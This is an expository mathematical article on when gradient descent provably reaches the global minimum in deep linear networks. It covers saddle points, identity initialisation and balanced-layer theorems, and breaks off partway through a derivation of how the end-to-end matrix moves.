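# Convergence guarantees for gradient descent in deep linear networks, and why they do not explain generalisation

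## Deep linear networks and the question of convergence

A deep linear network is a neural network in which each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Given an input vector x, a network of depth L outputs W_L…W_1x, where W_i is the weight matrix of layer i. An ordinary neural network also applies a non-linear function between layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that function, the layers are equivalent to a single matrix W = W_L…W_1, called the end-to-end matrix.

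Training a network means adjusting its weights, the entries of its layers, until its outputs are close to the desired ones on a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. From 2018 on, several groups proved that, under stated conditions, gradient descent brings the training error of a deep linear network down to its lowest possible value, and they bounded the number of steps this takes. Those theorems do not address how well the trained network predicts new examples.

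Nobody needs a deep linear network to fit a linear map, since ordinary least squares gives the best W by a formula. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, noted that many people found linear units uninteresting for this reason. They studied them because simulations had convinced researchers that gradient descent on non-linear networks seldom got stuck in bad solutions, but no mathematical result supported this belief, and the linear case was the obvious place to start. Extra layers also add nothing to what a linear network can represent, so any difference they make must come through training. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, use the model as a stand-in for practical deep learning for this reason. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, more cautiously treat the observed resemblance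 between linear and non-linear training as only a small piece of evidence that the simplified model is a decent one.

### The loss and the target matrix

Take m training examples. Put the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the desired outputs as the columns of Y. The squared loss is half the average squared error,

(1/2m) ‖WX − Y‖_F²,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Most of the convergence theorems work with a simpler expression, which Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, obtain by assuming whitened data: inputs transformed so that their uncentred covariance XXᵀ/m is the identity matrix. The derivation is short. Expanding the square gives

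(1/2m) tr(WXXᵀWᵀ) − (1/m) tr(WXYᵀ) + (1/2m) ‖Y‖_F²,

with tr for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Whitening turns the first term into ½‖W‖_F². If Φ stands for YXᵀ/m, the second term is −tr(WΦᵀ), which is exactly the cross term in ½‖W − Φ‖_F². Completing the square therefore gives

loss = ½‖W − Φ‖_F² + [(1/2m)‖Y‖_F² − ½‖Φ‖_F²].

The bracket does not depend on the weights. It is the error that no linear map can remove, and dropping it leaves the function that nearly all of the theory is about:

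ℓ(W_1, …, W_L) = ½‖W_L…W_1 − Φ‖_F².

Training now means factorising a fixed target matrix Φ into L matrices. The loss can reach zero for every Φ as long as no hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) is narrower than both the input and the output. A narrower layer would limit the rank of the product, which is its number of linearly independent rows.

Whitening requires examples that span the input space, so there must be at least as many examples as input dimensions. Φ is then the only end-to-end matrix with the lowest loss, so every global minimum (a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss) computes the same linear map. With fewer examples than dimensions, many end-to-end matrices fit the data equally well but can differ on new inputs. Whitening also changes the path of training. Although the first layer could undo the transformation of the inputs, gradient descent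 takes a different path on raw inputs, so a theorem about whitened data does not automatically apply to them.

### One layer, then two

Gradient descent updates every layer at once, by W_j(t+1) = W_j(t) − η ∂ℓ/∂W_j, where η is the step size. For the loss above the gradient is

∂ℓ/∂W_j = (W_L…W_{j+1})ᵀ (W − Φ) (W_{j−1}…W_1)ᵀ.

In the gradient, the other layers multiply the error W − Φ from both sides. If those layers are small, the gradient is small too, however large the error. Many proofs begin with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as η goes to zero. The weights then follow a smooth curve with dW_j/dt = −∂ℓ/∂W_j, which can be analysed directly with calculus. Extending the result to finite steps is usually the longer part of the proof.

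With a single layer, no other weight matrices multiply the error, so the gradient is W − Φ. Each step gives W(t+1) − Φ = (1 − η)(W(t) − Φ), which multiplies the loss by (1 − η)². At η = 0.1 that factor is 0.81, so every 66 steps cut the loss by a factor of about a million. Convergence is called linear when the excess loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor each step, so that reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) steps. The word "linear" refers to the straight line that the loss follows on a logarithmic plot, not to the linearity of the network.

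The single-layer loss is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point where a convex function has zero gradient is a global minimum. Cohen and Razin give a short proof that the loss is no longer convex when the network has two or more layers. When all the weights are zero, every gradient vanishes because it contains the product of the other layers. But the network then computes the zero map, which is not the best one unless Φ is zero, so this point has zero gradient without being a global minimum.

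The smallest example has one number per layer and the target −1, so the network must learn to flip the sign of its input:

ℓ(w_1, w_2) = ½(w_1w_2 + 1)².

*Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks* (Wu, Wang and Ma, 2019) uses the loss ½(w_1w_2 + 1)² to show what can go wrong. The minima are the points with w_1w_2 = −1, which form two branches of a hyperbola. The points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have loss 0, while the origin, halfway between them, has loss ½. The gradient at the origin is zero. Moving away from the origin, the loss rises along w_1 = w_2 = s, where it equals ½(1 + s²)², and at first falls along w_1 = −w_2 = s, where it equals ½(1 − s²)². The origin is therefore a saddle point, a point of zero gradient that is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

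If training starts with w_1 = w_2 = w > 0, both partial derivatives equal w(w² + 1), so the weights receive the same update and stay equal. Each step multiplies them by 1 − η(1 + w²). If the step size is small enough for this factor to be positive, the weights stay positive and shrink towards zero, and the loss approaches ½, although its minimum is 0. From w = 1 with η = 0.1, the weights go to 0.8 and then to about 0.67. A larger step might make both weights negative, but they would still be equal, so their product could not be −1.

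A random start would miss the line w_1 = w_2 with probability one, but gradient descent is still slow from starts close to it. Wu and colleagues ran it from (0.999, 1.001) and found that it lingered near the saddle before escaping. Gradient flow explains the delay. Near the origin, the difference between the two weights grows roughly like eᵗ, so with two layers each halving of the initial gap adds only about 0.7 units of time.

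### What the landscape theorems prove

The oldest work on the subject classifies the critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Baldi and Hornik did this for networks with one hidden layer, equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and a hidden layer no wider than these. They assumed that the covariance matrix of the best linear predictions has full rank and distinct eigenvalues. The loss then has one minimum, up to multiplying W_1 by an invertible matrix and W_2 by its inverse, which leaves the network's output unchanged. All other critical points are saddles. At the minimum, the network computes the least-squares map and projects the result onto the leading eigenvectors of that covariance matrix.

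They also asserted, without proof, that the main features carry over to several hidden layers. They warned that gradient descent "could get stuck in a saddle point". Simulations led them to think this unlikely, but later work still had to address it. Baldi, writing alone in *Linear Learning: Landscapes and Algorithms* (1989), added that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape, since fewer directions lead down from them.

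The proof for deeper networks came 27 years later. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, assumed squared loss, no more outputs than inputs, full rank for XXᵀ and XYᵀ, and distinct eigenvalues for the covariance matrix that Baldi and Hornik had used. Under these assumptions, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle, for any depth and any layer widths. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) proves the first conclusion more simply and needs only that X and Y have full row rank. It compares the deep network with a single matrix of limited rank. Every local minimum of the deep problem corresponds to a local minimum of the single-matrix problem, where all local minima are global.

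Laurent and von Brecht removed the conditions on the data and allowed any convex differentiable loss, but required every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. Their proof is elementary. At a local minimum, the gradient with respect to the last layer is zero, so G(W_{L−1}…W_1)ᵀ = 0, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end matrix. If the product W_{L−1}…W_1 sends no non-zero vector to zero, then G = 0, and the local minimum is global because the loss is convex. If the product sends some non-zero vector to zero, one can change the later layers slightly in directions that the earlier layers never reach, without changing the end-to-end matrix. All these altered settings are therefore local minima too, and their gradient conditions together imply that G = 0.

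Differentiability is essential here. Laurent and von Brecht's counterexample applies the convex function |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1 to the output (x, y) of a network that multiplies a number w by a column (a, b). At w = 0, a = 1, b = 0, the function equals 0. Near this point it equals |w|a − wb, which cannot be negative because a is close to 1 and b is close to 0. The point is therefore a local minimum, although the function's lowest value is −1.

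The absence of bad local minima also depends on linearity. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) shows that small nonlinearities can introduce them, and gives a further proof that deep linear networks have only global minima and saddles. Kawaguchi had already argued that depth alone creates no bad local minima, so any in a non-linear network must come from its nonlinearities.

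*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025), a recent survey, describes the saddles more exactly for networks with no layer narrower than the output. It assumes that the singular values of Φ, the factors by which Φ stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, are non-zero and distinct. At every critical point the end-to-end matrix equals Φ with some of its singular values deleted, and the loss is half the sum of the squares of the deleted values, so each saddle is a partial solution. A network with ten outputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such combinations, of which exactly one has zero loss.

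### Why the absence of bad minima is not enough

The scalar example satisfies every landscape theorem above, yet gradient descent from (1, 1) still fails on it. Some general results do use the absence of bad local minima to show that an algorithm reaches a global minimum. Arora and colleagues explain that these results require some smoothness and that every saddle be strict, which means that the loss curves downward there in at least one direction. Equivalently, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue at the saddle. The origin of ½(w_1w_2 + 1)² is a strict saddle because the eigenvalues there are 1 and −1. Kawaguchi proved that under his conditions all saddles are strict when there is one hidden layer, so a convergence proof based on the landscape is possible for L = 2.

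At depth three it closes. Take the target 1 and expand:

½(w_1w_2w_3 − 1)² = ½ − w_1w_2w_3 + ½(w_1w_2w_3)².

The lowest-order term after the constant is a product of three weights, so all first and second derivatives are zero at the origin. The Hessian there is the zero matrix, which has no negative eigenvalue. But the origin is not a minimum, because setting w_1 = w_2 = w_3 = s gives a loss of ½(1 − s³)², which is below the origin's ½ for every small positive s. Cohen and Razin extend the argument to every depth of three or more and every analytic loss (one that equals its own Taylor series around each point) that does not have a local minimum at the zero map. Kawaguchi left open the problem of how to handle such saddles in general deep models.

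Gradient descent is also slow to leave non-strict saddles, even when it starts in the right direction. If all L weights equal s and the target is 1, gradient flow obeys ds/dt = s^{L−1}(1 − s^L), which Wendin and Altafini use to describe the plateau around the origin. Starting from s = 0.01, the weights take about 5 units of time to reach order 1 at depth two, about 100 at depth three and about 5,000 at depth four. A theorem that classifies critical points is the same at all three depths and gives no convergence time. On one-dimensional networks with commonly used starting weights, the number of steps can even grow exponentially with depth.

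Finite steps add another difficulty, because gradient descent can be unstable at a minimum if the step size η is too large. At a minimum of the two-weight example, the loss has curvature w_1² + w_2² across the valley, and gradient descent is stable there only if η is below 2/(w_1² + w_2²). This limit is 1 at the minimum (1, −1) but about 0.02 at (10, −0.1). The curvature grows without bound along the valley, so no single step size is stable at every minimum. Arora and colleagues show that gradient descent can diverge even when it starts in a region where all critical points are global minima.

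To prove convergence, researchers study the path gradient descent takes rather than the whole loss landscape. The bad parts of the landscape matter only if the weights pass near them, and the paths of gradient descent may cover a negligible part of the space. Researchers choose a starting point, follow the weights from there, and prove that they stay where the gradient is large compared with the loss.

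The two-weight example is small enough to carry out such a proof in full. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which here gives

dℓ/dt = −(w_1² + w_2²)(w_1w_2 + 1)² = −2(w_1² + w_2²) ℓ.

The loss decays exponentially as long as the weights keep away from the origin. What keeps them away is a conservation law: w_1² and w_2² change at the same speed, so q = w_1² − w_2² stays constant throughout training. Since w_1² + w_2² is at least |q|, it follows that

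ℓ(t) ≤ e^{−2|q|t} ℓ(0).

Training from any starting point with |w_1| ≠ |w_2| therefore converges to zero loss at an explicit rate, and the proof doesn't require classifying any saddles. The bound can be very loose. At the starting point (0.999, 1.001), |q| = 0.004, so the bound guarantees only that the loss falls by a factor of e every 125 units of time, while the exact solution has a loss below 0.01 by time 8.

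For matrices, the conserved quantities are W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ, one for each pair of neighbouring layers, and the layers are balanced when all of these are zero. In the scalar case, this means q = 0, and the bound above becomes vacuous. Weights that start with equal signs then converge to the saddle, while weights that start with opposite signs converge to a minimum. A convergence theorem for balanced layers therefore needs a further assumption about the initialisation or the target. This applies to the simplest initialisation, where every layer is the identity matrix. That initialisation is balanced and corresponds to the point (1, 1) in the two-weight example.

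## Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018): starting every layer at the identity

When every layer starts at the identity matrix, the network computes the identity map before training, and whether gradient descent succeeds depends mainly on the target matrix. Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, proved that gradient descent reaches the global minimum if the target is very close to the identity, or if it is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues. They also proved that if the target is symmetric and has a negative eigenvalue, gradient descent never reaches the global minimum when the number of layers is even.

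In their setting, inputs and outputs have the same dimension d, so every layer is a d × d matrix. They average the loss over the whole distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set, so there is no sampling error and no gap between training error and test error. They also assume that the inputs are whitened, so the excess loss is again ½‖W − Φ‖_F². The theorems hold for finite training sets too.

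### Layers near the identity

The identity starting point comes from residual networks, a design for very deep networks. A residual layer computes x + h(x) instead of h(x), so it passes its input on unchanged when all its weights are zero. In the linear case each layer is W_i = I + A_i, so starting every A_i at zero is the same as starting every W_i at the identity. Gradient descent then takes the same steps whether it updates the A_i or the W_i.

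Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, asked which linear maps a network can build from layers that all stay near the identity. In the easy cases, a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues is the product of L copies of its L-th root, and a rotation by an angle θ is the product of L rotations by θ/L. They proved that if Φ has a positive determinant and singular values between e^{−b} and e^b, and the depth L is at least 3b, then Φ has an exact factorisation in which every layer differs from the identity by at most (4π + 3b)/L in spectral norm (the largest singular value of the difference). For singular values between 1/10 and 10, the bound is about 19.5/L, or roughly 0.19 with a hundred layers.

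A target with a negative determinant has no such factorisation, because any matrix at a spectral distance of less than 1 from the identity has a positive determinant, and so does any product of such matrices. Hardt and Ma fix this by adding one more coordinate to the data and requiring the network to flip that coordinate's sign, which makes the determinant of the enlarged target positive.

They also showed that the loss has a steep gradient near the identity. Suppose every layer lies within a < 1 of the identity, so that all its singular values are at least 1 − a. The gradient for one layer is the error W − Φ multiplied by the other L − 1 layers, and each of these can shrink it by a factor of 1 − a at worst. The gradient for that layer therefore has Frobenius norm at least (1 − a)^{L−1}‖W − Φ‖_F. Squaring, adding up over the L layers and using ‖W − Φ‖_F² = 2ℓ gives

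‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ 2Lℓ(1 − a)^{2(L−1)}.

Bartlett and colleagues give this bound as 4ℓL(1 − a)^{2L}. The 4 is correct for Hardt and Ma's loss, which has no factor of ½. With the ½, the 4 should be a 2, as one can check at the start of training, where a = 0 and ‖∇ℓ‖² is exactly 2Lℓ. The theorem that uses the bound still holds after this correction.

So inside this region, the gradient vanishes only at a global minimum. Hardt and Ma noted that this does not prove convergence, because gradient descent might leave the region. A proof that the weights stay inside was still needed.

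### Targets close to the identity

Theorem 1 of Bartlett and colleagues proves convergence for targets near the identity. If the initial loss is below a certain constant and the step size is small enough, gradient descent converges at a linear rate. The proof tracks the loss ℓ(t) and the largest spectral distance r(t) from the identity that any layer has reached by step t. While r is small, the gradient is steep and the loss falls quickly. The steps get shorter as the loss falls, which keeps r small.

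A finite step can overshoot, so the proof first needs a limit on how fast the gradient changes. If every layer has spectral norm at most 1 + z, and Φ has norm at most (1 + z)^L, then the Hessian has Frobenius norm at most 3Ld⁵(1 + z)^{2L}. For any η below the reciprocal of this bound, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇ℓ‖². Combined with the gradient bound (and with the exponent rounded up to 2L), this gives

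ℓ(t+1) ≤ (1 − ηL(1 − r(t))^{2L}) ℓ(t).

For the drift, the gradient of a single layer has norm at most (1 + r)^L √(2ℓ), so

r(t+1) ≤ r(t) + η(1 + r(t))^L √(2ℓ(t)).

Now fix a constant c > 1 and suppose that r has stayed below (ln c)/L so far. Then (1 + r)^L is at most c, and (1 − r)^{2L} is at least 1/c⁴ provided that r is no more than 3/4. Each step therefore multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηL/c⁴, and its square root by at most 1 − ηL/(2c⁴). The drifts form a geometric series, whose sum is at most

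ηc√(2ℓ(0)) · 2c⁴/(ηL) = 2c⁵√(2ℓ(0))/L.

The step size cancels. If this total is at most (ln c)/L, the layers stay in the region where the estimates hold, and the induction continues for all t.

At the start √(2ℓ(0)) is just the distance ‖I − Φ‖_F, so the condition becomes

‖I − Φ‖_F ≤ (ln c)/(2c⁵).

The constant c can be chosen freely. The right-hand side is largest at ln c = 1/5, where it equals 1/(10e) ≈ 0.037. (The published proof loses a factor of two when it sums the series, which exactly offsets the 4 that should have been a 2.) With this c, the condition r ≤ 3/4 holds at every depth. Arora and colleagues confirm that 1/(10e) is the largest distance this proof can give, and their own theorem raises the distance to 0.5.

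A distance of 0.037 is very small. In the plane, it allows a rotation of about 1.5 degrees. The Frobenius norm also combines deviations across dimensions, so in 100 dimensions, a target that stretches every direction equally can stretch each by at most 0.37%.

The guaranteed speed is pessimistic too, because of the d⁵ in the Hessian bound. For d = 10, the largest permitted step size is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶/L, and the theorem then guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of e about every 1.5 million steps. But if Φ = I, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the starting point is only L, whatever the dimension. The d⁵ comes from bounding a large matrix entry by entry, so it does not predict training time.

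### Symmetric targets with positive eigenvalues

Theorem 2 allows the target to be any distance from the identity, as long as it is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive.

The proof works because the layers never become different from one another. Suppose that at some step all of them equal the same matrix M, and that M is a polynomial in Φ, as the identity is. Then M is symmetric and commutes with Φ, and the gradient M^{L−1}(M^L − Φ) is the same for every layer. After the update the layers are still equal, and still a polynomial in Φ. They therefore share the eigenvectors of Φ throughout training, and the matrix problem splits into d separate scalar problems. For an eigenvalue μ of Φ, the matching eigenvalue s of each layer follows

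s(t+1) = s(t) + η s(t)^{L−1} (μ − s(t)^L), with s(0) = 1,

and it ought to end at μ^{1/L}.

Each step moves s towards μ^{1/L}, since s is below μ^{1/L} exactly when s^L is below μ. The step doesn't overshoot if η ≤ 1/(L(1 + ‖Φ‖₂²)), where ‖Φ‖₂ is the spectral norm, here the largest eigenvalue. This is because μ − s^L equals μ^{1/L} − s times a sum of L positive terms, and the bound on η keeps the whole multiplier of μ^{1/L} − s in the update at or below 1. So s stays between 1 and μ^{1/L} and cannot come near zero unless μ is small. If γ < 1 is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of Φ, each step multiplies the remaining gap by at most 1 − ηLγ².

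With two layers, a target eigenvalue of 4 and η = 0.025, which is below the limit of 1/34 ≈ 0.029, each layer's eigenvalue should reach 2.

| Step | s | s² | Loss ½(s² − 4)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 1.075 | 1.156 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 1.151 | 1.326 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 1.228 | 1.509 | 3.10 |
| 4 | 1.305 | 1.703 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 1.697 | 2.881 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 1.957 | 3.832 | 0.014 |

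The steps hardly change in size at first, because the growth of s offsets the shrinking error. Near the end, each step multiplies the gap 2 − s by about 0.8, whereas the proof guarantees only a factor of about 0.95 per step.

Small eigenvalues take much longer. If the same target also has an eigenvalue of 0.01, the step size must still stay below 1/34 because of the eigenvalue of 4. Each step then eventually multiplies the gap for the small eigenvalue by only 0.9995, so shrinking it by a factor of e takes 2,000 steps. This is why the number of steps in Theorem 2 depends polynomially on the ratio ‖Φ‖₂/γ. It depends on the dimension and the accuracy only through log(d/ε), which is much better than the d⁵ in Theorem 1.

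The theorem also requires a depth of at least a constant times ln(‖Φ‖₂/γ), so that the L-th roots of the eigenvalues are close to 1. The argument against overshooting does not use this condition, and the two-layer example converges without it.

### Asymmetric targets need a different algorithm

For an asymmetric Φ, this argument fails at the second step of gradient descent. The gradient contains transposes of the layers, which generally no longer commute with Φ, so different layers receive different updates.

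Bartlett and colleagues still obtain convergence for a class of asymmetric targets, those with uᵀΦu > γ for every unit vector u and some γ > 0. Geometrically, Φ turns no vector by 90 degrees or more. Rotations by an acute angle belong to this class, and so do weighted sums of the identity and a reflection in which the identity has the larger weight. Their method, the power projection algorithm, starts each layer at γ^{1/L}I and then repeats three operations:

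1. Take an ordinary gradient step on every layer.
2. Multiply the layers together and replace the product by the nearest matrix A, in Frobenius norm, with uᵀAu ≥ γ for every unit vector u.
3. Split A into L new layers by a balanced factorisation.

The projection cannot raise the loss, because the set of permitted matrices is convex and contains Φ. It also keeps every singular value of the product at γ or above. But the product could have large singular values while one of its layers had a tiny one, and the balanced factorisation prevents this. It begins with the polar decomposition A = RP, where R is orthogonal (a rotation, for matrices in this class) and P is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. Each new layer performs 1/L of the rotation, Q = R^{1/L}, and 1/L of the stretching, S = P^{1/L}. The i-th layer is

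A_i = Q^{L−i+1} S Q^{−(L−i)}.

The layers applied earlier have already turned the space, so the extra powers of Q around S turn the directions of stretching to match. The product A_1A_2…A_L equals A, and the singular values of every layer are the L-th roots of those of A. A short calculation gives A_iᵀA_i = A_{i+1}A_{i+1}ᵀ, so the new layers are balanced in the same sense as in the conservation law for gradient flow.

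When every singular value of every layer is at least γ^{1/L}, the gradient bound gives a linear convergence rate. Gradient descent then takes on the order of (d⁵‖Φ‖_F²/γ²) log(‖Φ‖_F²/ε) steps.

Unlike plain gradient descent, this algorithm discards the individual layers after every step and rebuilds them from their product, using matrix roots that no one computes when training a network. The user also has to know a suitable γ in advance. Bartlett and colleagues offer the algorithm as a tractable substitute for penalties that encourage positivity and balance between layers. Theorem 3 is evidence that these two properties are enough for convergence, but not that gradient descent would maintain them on its own.

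### Negative eigenvalues

Suppose instead that Φ is symmetric and has an eigenvalue −λ < 0. The layers still stay equal to one another, by the same induction as for positive eigenvalues. At even depth the corresponding eigenvalue of the product is s^L, an even power of a real number, so it cannot be negative. That direction alone contributes ½(s^L + λ)² to the loss, and therefore

ℓ(t) ≥ λ²/2 at every step t.

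This bound holds for any step sizes, even with regularisation toward the identity. Theorem 4 adds a penalty proportional to Σ‖W_i − I‖_F² to the loss. The gradient of the penalty is the same polynomial in Φ for every layer, so the layers stay equal and the bound still holds. In Theorem 5, the algorithm moves each layer back to within a fixed spectral distance of the identity after every step, which again changes all layers in the same way. If that distance is at most 1, the layers cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the result also covers odd depths.

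Without such a restriction, gradient descent can reach a negative target when the depth is odd, but only with large steps. With three layers, target −1 and η = 0.6, the first step takes s from 1 to −0.2, and later steps take it to the correct value of −1. With small steps, s shrinks towards zero without crossing it, as in the two-weight example that starts at (1, 1). At s = 0, each layer is at distance 1 from the identity, which is the edge of the region where the gradient bound is useful.

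Gradient descent from the identity can fail even when the target has a factorisation into near-identity layers. A target with a single negative eigenvalue has no such factorisation, because its determinant is negative. But the target diag(−λ, −λ, 1, …, 1) has determinant λ², which is positive, so Hardt and Ma's theorem applies to it. For λ = 1, the target is a half-turn in a plane, and a hundred layers can produce it by turning 1.8 degrees each, which puts every layer within about 0.03 of the identity. Gradient descent never finds this solution. The loss starts at 4 and cannot fall below 1, because both negative eigenvalues contribute. A half-turn can go clockwise or anticlockwise, and nothing in the identity start or the target favours either direction, so the gradient is a diagonal matrix at every step and no rotation begins.

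Hardt and Ma's extra coordinate doesn't help gradient descent either, because it makes the determinant positive by adding a second negative eigenvalue and leaves the first unchanged.

The target diag(−λ, 1, …, 1) lies at Frobenius distance 1 + λ from the identity, so gradient descent fails for some target at every distance above 1. But when λ is small, the guaranteed excess loss of λ²/2 is also small. A symmetric target at a distance below 1 has only positive eigenvalues, so gradient descent with small steps reaches it.

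### How much depends on the exact symmetry

All of these failures require the layers to be exactly equal, which they would not be after a random start. But Bartlett and colleagues point out that nearly equal layers can still cause problems. The weights after a given number of steps depend continuously on the starting weights, so from a start very close to the identity, gradient descent follows the failing path for a long time before it can leave. Shamir (2018) studied random perturbations in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* and proved that with scalar layers near 1, this delay can grow exponentially with depth.

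At depth two there is a precise condition under which the delay is limited. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, define a quantity called the support gap, which depends only on the starting weights and stays constant under gradient flow. For two square layers it is positive exactly when the eigenvalues of W_1W_1ᵀ − W_2ᵀW_2 are all positive or all negative, and it then equals the smallest of their absolute values, g. For every target, gradient flow satisfies

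ℓ(t) ≤ e^{−2gt} ℓ(0).

This is the matrix version of the bound with |w_1² − w_2²| for two scalar weights. Zhang and Peyré extend the result to gradient descent with sufficiently small steps. Two identity layers have g = 0. Starting the first layer at 1.1 times the identity instead gives g = 0.21, and the loss of this two-layer network then falls at least as fast as e^{−0.42t}, even for the target −I, where starting both layers at the identity fails.

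Random noise is a less reliable way to get a positive gap. With small independent noise added to two identity layers in many dimensions, W_1W_1ᵀ − W_2ᵀW_2 almost always has eigenvalues of both signs. The gap is then zero, so the theorem gives no rate, though gradient flow may still converge. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input and output combined, independent Gaussian weights give a positive gap with probability one.

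For deeper networks, Zhang and Peyré have only a conditional result, for residual networks in which each layer adds 1/L times a trainable product of two matrices to its input. Gradient flow converges at a linear rate if every layer's starting weights have a positive definite covariance and the products' spectral norms stay at or below some B < L throughout training. They stress that this bound is an extra assumption and does not follow from the conservation laws. It cannot hold for an invertible target with negative determinant, because it would keep every layer at a distance below 1 from the identity, and the product of the layers would then always have a positive determinant.

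## Arora, Cohen, Golowich and Hu (2018): balanced layers and a start close to the target

The theorems about starting from the identity cover only that starting point, and they need a target very close to the identity or layers that stay equal to one another. Arora and colleagues replaced the identity with two conditions that many starting points meet. Neighbouring layers must be nearly balanced, and the end-to-end matrix W must start closer to the target Φ than any matrix of lower rank is. Gradient descent then reaches the global minimum at a linear rate at any depth, even if the layers are rectangular and the target is not symmetric.

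### What gradient flow conserves

For two scalar weights, gradient flow keeps w_1² − w_2² constant. The matrix version takes only a few lines. Let G = W − Φ be the error. Layer j follows

dW_j/dt = −(W_L…W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_{j−1}…W_1)ᵀ.

Multiplying both sides on the right by W_jᵀ turns the right-hand side into −(W_L…W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_j…W_1)ᵀ. Multiplying the equation for layer j+1 on the left by W_{j+1}ᵀ produces the same expression, so

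W_{j+1}ᵀ (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_jᵀ.

We now add to each side its own transpose. By the product rule, the left side becomes the time derivative of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1}, and the right side becomes the time derivative of W_jW_jᵀ. The difference W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ therefore keeps its starting value. This holds for any differentiable loss that depends on the layers only through W, because the argument does not depend on the form of G.

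Layers that start balanced, with all these differences zero, therefore stay balanced. Each layer maps certain perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions and stretches each one by a singular value. The eigenvectors of W_jW_jᵀ are the output directions of layer j, and the eigenvectors of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} are the input directions of layer j+1. The eigenvalues of both matrices are the squared singular values. When the two matrices are equal, the output directions of one layer are the input directions of the next, and the next layer stretches them by the same factors. If each of L layers stretches a direction by s, together they stretch it by s^L.

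Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) showed in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* that the layers of a balanced network all share the same non-zero singular values, which are the L-th roots of those of the end-to-end matrix W. If W has singular values 8 and 1/8 in a balanced three-layer network, every layer has singular values 2 and 1/2. Without balance, we can infer little about the layers from W. In a two-layer scalar network, for example, weights as unequal as 75 and 0.01 have the moderate product 0.75.

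### The deficiency margin

In a balanced network, a layer can only come close to losing rank if W does. It remains to keep σ_min(W), the smallest singular value of W, away from zero. Arora and colleagues say that W has deficiency margin c > 0 with respect to Φ if

‖W − Φ‖_F ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c.

Every matrix W′ that is at least as close to Φ then has σ_min(W′) ≥ c. The proof uses two standard facts. Adding a matrix B to another matrix lowers the smallest singular value by at most the spectral norm of B, and the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. Hence

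σ_min(W′) ≥ σ_min(Φ) − ‖W′ − Φ‖₂ ≥ σ_min(Φ) − ‖W′ − Φ‖_F ≥ c.

The loss is ½‖W − Φ‖_F², so if training never raises the loss, W never moves further from Φ and keeps its full rank.

The distance from Φ to the nearest matrix of lower rank is σ_min(Φ). A positive margin therefore means the loss starts below ½σ_min(Φ)², the lowest loss a rank-deficient matrix can have. W is rank-deficient at every saddle of this loss, so with a positive margin the initial loss is lower than at any saddle.

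### The theorem

The data are whitened and the loss is squared error. Suppose that W starts with margin c and that the layers are δ-balanced, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ has Frobenius norm at most δ for every neighbouring pair, where

δ = c² / (256 L³ ‖Φ‖_F^{2(L−1)/L}).

Suppose also that the step size satisfies

η ≤ c^{(4L−2)/L} / (6144 L³ ‖Φ‖_F^{(6L−4)/L}).

Then the loss is at most ε after T steps of gradient descent, for any

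T ≥ log(ℓ(0)/ε) / (η c^{2(L−1)/L}).

With the largest permitted step size, the bound on the number of steps grows like L³ if the margin c and ‖Φ‖_F stay fixed. It also scales as c to the power −(6L−4)/L, so halving c in a very deep network multiplies the bound by almost 64.

### How the end-to-end matrix moves

The proof is short for gradient flow with perfectly balanced layers. Differentiating the product W_L…W_1 gives one term per layer:

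dW/dt = −Σ_j (W_L…W_{j+1})(W_L…W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_{j−1}…W_1)ᵀ(W_{j−1}…W_1).

Because the directions of neighbouring layers line up and their singular values agree, the factor to the left of G equals (WWᵀ)^{(L−j)/L}, and the factor to the right equals (WᵀW)^{(j−1)/L}. This leaves

dW/dt = −Σ_j (WWᵀ)^{(L−j)/L} G (WᵀW)^{(j−1)/L}.

The individual layers have dropped out, and so have the widths of the hidden layers. Arora, Cohen and Hazan, who derived this equation, read it as ordinary gradient flow for a single layer with a preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient by different factors in different directions. Let u_r be the output directions of W, v_s its input directions and σ_r, σ_s the matching singular values. The part of the gradient along u_rv_sᵀ gets the factor

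Σ_j σ_r^{2(L−j)/L} σ_s^{2(j−1)/L}.

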